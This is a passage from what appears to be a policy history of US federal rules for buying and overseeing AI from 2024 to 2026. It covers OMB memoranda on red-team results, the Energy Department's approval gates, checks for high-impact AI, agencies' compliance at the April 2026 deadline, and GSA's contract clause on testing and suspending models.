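The red-team requirement also covered only what Young called general-use enterprise-wide generative AI, meaning products such as a chatbot for all staff, which an agency buys for use in more than one part of the organisation and for purposes too broad to define in advance. A specialised model that recommends which disability claims to refuse would have been outside the requirement, although its mistakes could do more harm. For AI that affected people's rights or safety, Young relied on other terms, such as giving the agency enough access and time to test the product in realistic conditions. Young strongly encouraged agencies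 to ask for red-team results in other generative AI contracts.

The requirement applied to tenders that agencies issued from 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memorandum's date. On 3 April, 11 days later, the Trump administration's budget director, Russell Vought, replaced the memorandum. Some agencies may have asked for red-team results earlier or voluntarily, but the requirement applied for far too short a time to learn whether it led to better purchases.

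### What the replacement kept

The new purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), mentions red teaming once, in a footnote. The footnote concerns agencies' development of testing methods for general use, which the memorandum does not govern.

The replacement is still demanding on testing. When agencies evaluate bids, they must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable", including specialised AI. For a buyer, trying a product is usually better than reading the vendor's account of its own tests. An agency that wants the disability benefit model, for example, could run each bidder's product on a few thousand old claims and compare the recommendations with decisions that its best officers have checked. Vought also says that agencies should base their independent evaluations on data that the vendor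 cannot access and that is as close as possible to the data the system will process in use.

Each purchase also starts with a team of officials from different fields drawing up an initial list of risks. This is the closest the memorandum comes to a pre-mortem. The team could easily hold a pre-mortem to produce the list, but it could also copy the list from the last purchase.

The duty to test has two weaknesses. The word "practicable" gives officials working to a deadline a lot of discretion. The stated aim of testing is also only to understand a product's capabilities and limitations. As in Canada, an agency can therefore comply without trying to make the product fail.

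Two smaller changes reduced what people learn about faults. Young had told agencies, wherever practicable, to make vendors report serious AI incidents, typically within 72 hours, but the replacement has no such term. Under the 2024 text, contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing how they tested a product and what they found, while the 2025 text protects only their right to disclose a vendor's tests and results "internally". A vendor could therefore ask for a contract that keeps a bad result from the public, including a city about to buy the same product.

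The replacement memorandum took effect for new tenders on 30 September 2025. It had cancelled its predecessor in April, so neither memorandum applied to new tenders for almost six months.

### Red teaming for bias

Red teaming returned to the purchasing rules in December 2025, in a much weaker form, with OMB's memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum implements "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," an executive order that President Trump signed that July. The order set out two "unbiased AI principles," which say that large language models should be truthful and politically neutral. M-26-04 applies these principles to every large language model that agencies buy, except those in national security systems.

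*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for other information, such as the vendor's "use of red teaming" to protect against bias.

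The table follows the requirement through the three memoranda.

| | September 2024 (M-24-18) | April 2025 (M-25-22) | December 2025 (M-26-04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which products? | General-use generative AI | Most AI, except common commercial products with minor AI features | Large language models |
| Must agencies obtain red-team results? | Yes | No | No, but they may ask about red teaming |
| Which risks? | Those the agency chooses, with nine suggested | Any relevant to the purchase | Untruthful or politically biased output |
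| Must agencies test the product themselves before award? | They must compare products on evidence, including safety | Yes, as far as practicable | The memorandum adds no such duty |

The change of subject matters as much as the change from "must" to "may". An agency that asks only about bias won't learn about other weaknesses, such as those attackers used in the hijacking contest described earlier.

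Buyers may learn more than the memorandum requires. Vought notes that model cards often describe the risks a developer has identified and what it has done about them. An agency may also use the documents to compare bids on other grounds, if its tender says so. In both cases, the agency depends on what the vendor chooses to test and write down. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

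The memorandum gives agencies a strong means of enforcement. They should make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies are free to write similar terms for security flaws or dangerous errors. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### A stricter version at the Energy Department

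The Department of Energy has used the memorandum to ask for considerably more. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing officials dated 8 May, contains a standard contract clause requiring the vendor to describe, if the government asks, the red teaming and other adversarial testing it did before releasing the product. This part of the clause does not limit the request to tests for bias.

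The letter also moves the analysis earlier. The office that wants an AI system must complete an impact assessment before it issues the tender or, for small and simple purchases, before it awards the contract. If the system is high-impact, the department cannot award the contract until its chief AI officer has agreed in writing and its cybersecurity officials have approved. Lawyers and, where relevant, a privacy officer must also review the purchase.

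This approval requirement is a gate in the strict sense because the approving officials can stop a project before the department owes a vendor anything, although they work for the same department and may want the project to succeed. If the chief AI officer thinks a model for inspecting nuclear equipment has had too little testing, the purchase has to wait.

After the award, the department can withhold payment if a vendor does not correct a breach of the clause. Vendors must also give advance written notice of changes that are reasonably likely to affect safety, accuracy or neutrality.

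However, the letter applies only when AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying. For now, it also excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories. The department says it needs further guidance because the policy is hard to apply to research. That is reasonable for an experimental model that nobody relies on, but the laboratories also use AI for ordinary office work.

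### The checks for high-impact AI

Most agencies have no such gate before they buy. Their main protection is M-25-21, a memorandum on using AI that Vought issued in April 2025, on the same day as the purchasing memorandum. M-25-21 also affects purchases because contracts must be consistent with it.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or significant effects on rights or safety. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding who can receive federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a particular use in one of these areas is not high-impact must explain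 why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

For high-impact AI, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, which includes an independent review;
- monitor the system for harm and declining performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer people a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal;
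- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

The tests must reflect what the agency expects to happen in the real world. If the agency cannot see the vendor's code or data, it must still test the system, either by putting questions to it and studying the answers or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Red teams use the first method on closed products. The memorandum lists deliberate manipulation of AI among its sources of risk, but it never requires a test in which someone attempts it.

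The independent reviewer of the impact assessment must work for the agency and must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer's comments go into the assessment. The official who signs it to accept the risk must see the comments but can sign despite any objections.

Vought also encourages agencies to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk, provided they are accountable for the AI's intended results. This makes some sense because these officials understand the work and must answer for a failure. But it can also give the decision to the person who most wants the system, as happened with HealthCare.gov's security authorisation.

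The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a scheme like Robodebt. The memorandum also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. People must be able to opt out of these pilots when possible, and the agency should still apply the checks where practicable. Amsterdam's live trial of Smart Check, which was short and let applicants opt out, could probably have qualified for this exemption, although Canada's directive would have required an assessment.

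### Waivers and the duty to stop

A chief AI officer can waive any of the checks for a particular system if that check would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment ...". The second ground is broad, but the officer must give reasons in writing, tell OMB within 30 days, confirm each year that the waiver is still valid and publish a summary. These duties make the civilian waiver much easier to review than the one for autonomous weapons.

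The strongest rule required agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use of AI that did not comply with the minimum checks by 3 April 2026. A missing check is supposed to end the use of a system without anyone having to argue for ending it. Most of the reviews in this history, from the early reports on Universal Credit to the Pentagon's weapons tests, did not work this way.

An agency can complete every required check and still get a bad result. Suppose it tests the disability benefit model and finds that the model wrongly recommends refusal for 8% of eligible claimants. If the agency completes the other checks and an official accepts the risk, the model appears to comply. The memorandum requires agencies to stop using AI when they cannot properly reduce its risks, and to have a plan to discontinue it when it is "not performing at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what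 level is appropriate. Amsterdam had the same difficulty when it tried to judge Smart Check without having set a limit in advance.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a year to prepare, and in some respects two, because the Biden administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their public AI inventories.

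| Agency | High-impact AI in its inventory | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed uses | Completed all nine compliance fields for each; withdrew or retired four others |
| Labor | One use | Reported full compliance, and had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | One use | Reported proper safeguards, but its inventory showed an unfinished independent review |
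| State | Two uses, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; listed no appeal process for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed use | Had not met every requirement; moved a records system out of the category |
| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified | Moved both out of the category |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected this as an excuse because the department had known the date for a year.

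The missing inventory matters most at agencies like Homeland Security, which uses a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify. Its officers photograph people, and the app checks their faces against a database. If it matches a face to the wrong person, an officer could detain someone who has done nothing wrong. Without the inventory, the public could not tell whether the department had run its tests or skipped them.

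Still, the deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, and Labor reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Few of the reviews described earlier had as much effect. But the four uses were only about 4% of the 94 that Veterans Affairs had deployed, and any that went back to development could return once they comply.

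### Leaving the category

An agency can also avoid the checks by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a related tool for building chatbots, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The decision was probably right, because an assistant that drafts emails is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. It would be wrong if a manager began using the same assistant to rank job applicants. A check tied to the purchase or to a software update would miss that new use, because the product itself would not have changed.

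FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using a waiver, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department waived the independent review but did not class the tool as high-impact, so it apparently didn't need the waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks waivers may become more common and could show how well the rules are working. For now, agencies need them less because reclassifying a system removes all the checks at once.

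### Completed forms and evidence of testing

Veterans Affairs has the most complete record, with nine fields for each of 90 AI uses, or 810 entries. The entries show that somebody in the department addressed every requirement, which is an achievement for an organisation of that size, but they are weak evidence that the systems are safe.

Some of these tools help review the results of colonoscopies and breast examinations. Suppose one of them misses cancer in one of every 50 patients who have it. If testers try it on 30 patients with cancer, there is a 55% chance (0.98<sup>30</sup>) that it will find every case. With 300 patients, the chance falls to about 0.2%. In both cases, the department could truthfully record that it had tested the tool before deployment. A doctor would want to know how many patients it was tested on, how many cancers it missed and how often doctors miss them without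 it.

NASA's entry shows the opposite problem, since its spokesperson's assurance was more favourable than its inventory. The form was useful there because it let outsiders spot the difference.

The memorandum requires agencies to publish their inventories and a summary of each waiver, but it does not require them to publish the impact assessments or test results. Canadian departments must publish their assessments. Adding three fields to the American inventory, for the number of cases tested, the error rate and the date, would be a modest improvement. An agency that had tested its system properly could fill them in within minutes.

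### The General Services Administration's clause

The newest of these rules is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November.

The clause's scope narrowed during drafting. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required officials to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) show that by the summer the clause's title referred only to data within large language models. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final version covers chatbots, AI agents and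 other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would cover the disability benefit model if that model used a language model to read claims, but not if it was an ordinary statistical model.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the clause as reserving the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government may also suspend use of the model at any time, so an agency that finds a serious fault can switch it off without first proving a breach of contract. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which helps if a vendor's standard terms restrict testing.

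Vendors must also tell the government about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They have seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse.

A seven-day delay in giving notice can affect many cases in a busy service. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise 2,000 claims every working day, and an update makes it leave out an important medical condition in one summary in 100. If the vendor gives notice on the seventh day, staff will already have worked from about 10,000 summaries, 100 of them with the error. The Energy Department's demand for advance notice is better because it lets the office test the update first. Both versions depend on the vendor realising that its product has become worse. An update that improves a model's average performance could still make it worse at reading one type of medical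 form, and the vendor may never have tested that.

### Testing before the award

An agency has these powers only once it has signed a contract. It may assess a model but is not required to, and it could use one for years without doing so. Before the award, buyers still depend on the April 2025 memorandum's instruction to test bids as far as practicable.

The table puts the five questions from the first section to the three sets of rules.

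| Question | Checks for high-impact AI | Energy's purchasing letter | GSA's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the analysis? | A high-impact use | A purchase that is mainly for AI | The government's decision to test a model under contract |
| How independent are its authors? | The agency's own staff, with one reviewer from outside the development team | The office that wants the system, with approval from other officials if it is high-impact | Government testers |
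| What may they examine? | The working system, at least through its outputs | The plan and, on request, the vendor's red-team information | The working model |
| Who receives the findings? | The official who accepts the risk | The approving officials | The government |
| Who has stopping power? | The agency, which must stop a non-compliant use | The chief AI officer and cybersecurity officials, before a high-impact award | The government, at any time after the award |

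An agency could copy Energy's approvals before the award, use M-25-22 to test bidders' products, and rely on GSA's clause when a vendor later changes the model. Nothing in the memoranda prevents this, but the agency would need staff with the time and skill to do it, and the rules encourage agencies to speed up their use of AI.

### Suppliers' objections

Companies' strongest objections concerned political neutrality and open-source AI. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the June draft. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the entire rule. Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, had found contractors somewhat happier with the June draft than with the first.

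GSA responded by removing most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must now make reasonable efforts to ensure that their models' answers to factual questions are accurate and indicate any uncertainty. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change and called the old requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

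The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what this phrase meant. Her objection is practical as well as political, because testers need to agree on what counts as a failure. That was sometimes hard even with the fairly clear rules in NIST's pilot. If the standard is undefined, two officials could run the same test and reach opposite conclusions, and a vendor could not prepare for it.

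The power to suspend a model raises a similar concern. The June draft allowed the government to suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues", but the final clause omits this limit. An agency can therefore act quickly when it suspects a danger it cannot yet prove, but an official could also suspend a model for giving an unwelcome answer. Anex-Ries thinks the final clause leaves less room for such political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some. If the agency had to record its reason within a few days, it could still act quickly, and abuse would be easier to detect.

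Some of the other changes simply reduced vendors' costs. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, and the clause now binds only subcontractors that handle government data. Its rules on foreign control no longer apply to fully open models, which are released with their code and training data. Models released with only their weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, are not exempt. When the government ends a contract for cause, GSA now limits what the vendor must pay towards shutting the system down to 25% of the affected order's value.

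The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, still thinks parts of the clause could discourage its members from selling to the government. That would harm public safety as well as business if the companies that leave have the better products. But vendors rarely objected to testing itself, at least in FedScoop's accounts. They mainly objected to vague standards, open-source rules and responsibility for other companies' work, so a clear requirement for red-team results might meet less resistance.

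GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a temporary departure from its regulations that the agency can use immediately. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment will follow, so the terms could change again.

### Sharing the work of testing

It would be wasteful for every agency to red-team the same chatbot. If 20 agencies each spent $100,000 on similar tests, they would spend $2 million on findings that may largely overlap. A single $500,000 test could be far more thorough, and each agency could spend a little more to test the model on its own forms and rules.

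The 2024 memorandum let agencies accept test documents from the US AI Safety Institute as part of a vendor's evidence. The institute has since become CAISI, the centre that analysed the hijacking contest. Neither later purchasing memorandum mentions it. But Vought told agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance, and ordered GSA to build an online collection of purchasing tools and advice that only federal agencies can open.

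That collection would be a sensible place for red-team findings, including failures that vendors have not yet fixed. But states and cities cannot open it, though they buy many of the same products and have far fewer specialists. Federal agencies would have to withhold details that could help attackers, but they could publish a summary of the rest for each AI product they test, as California did with its voting machines.
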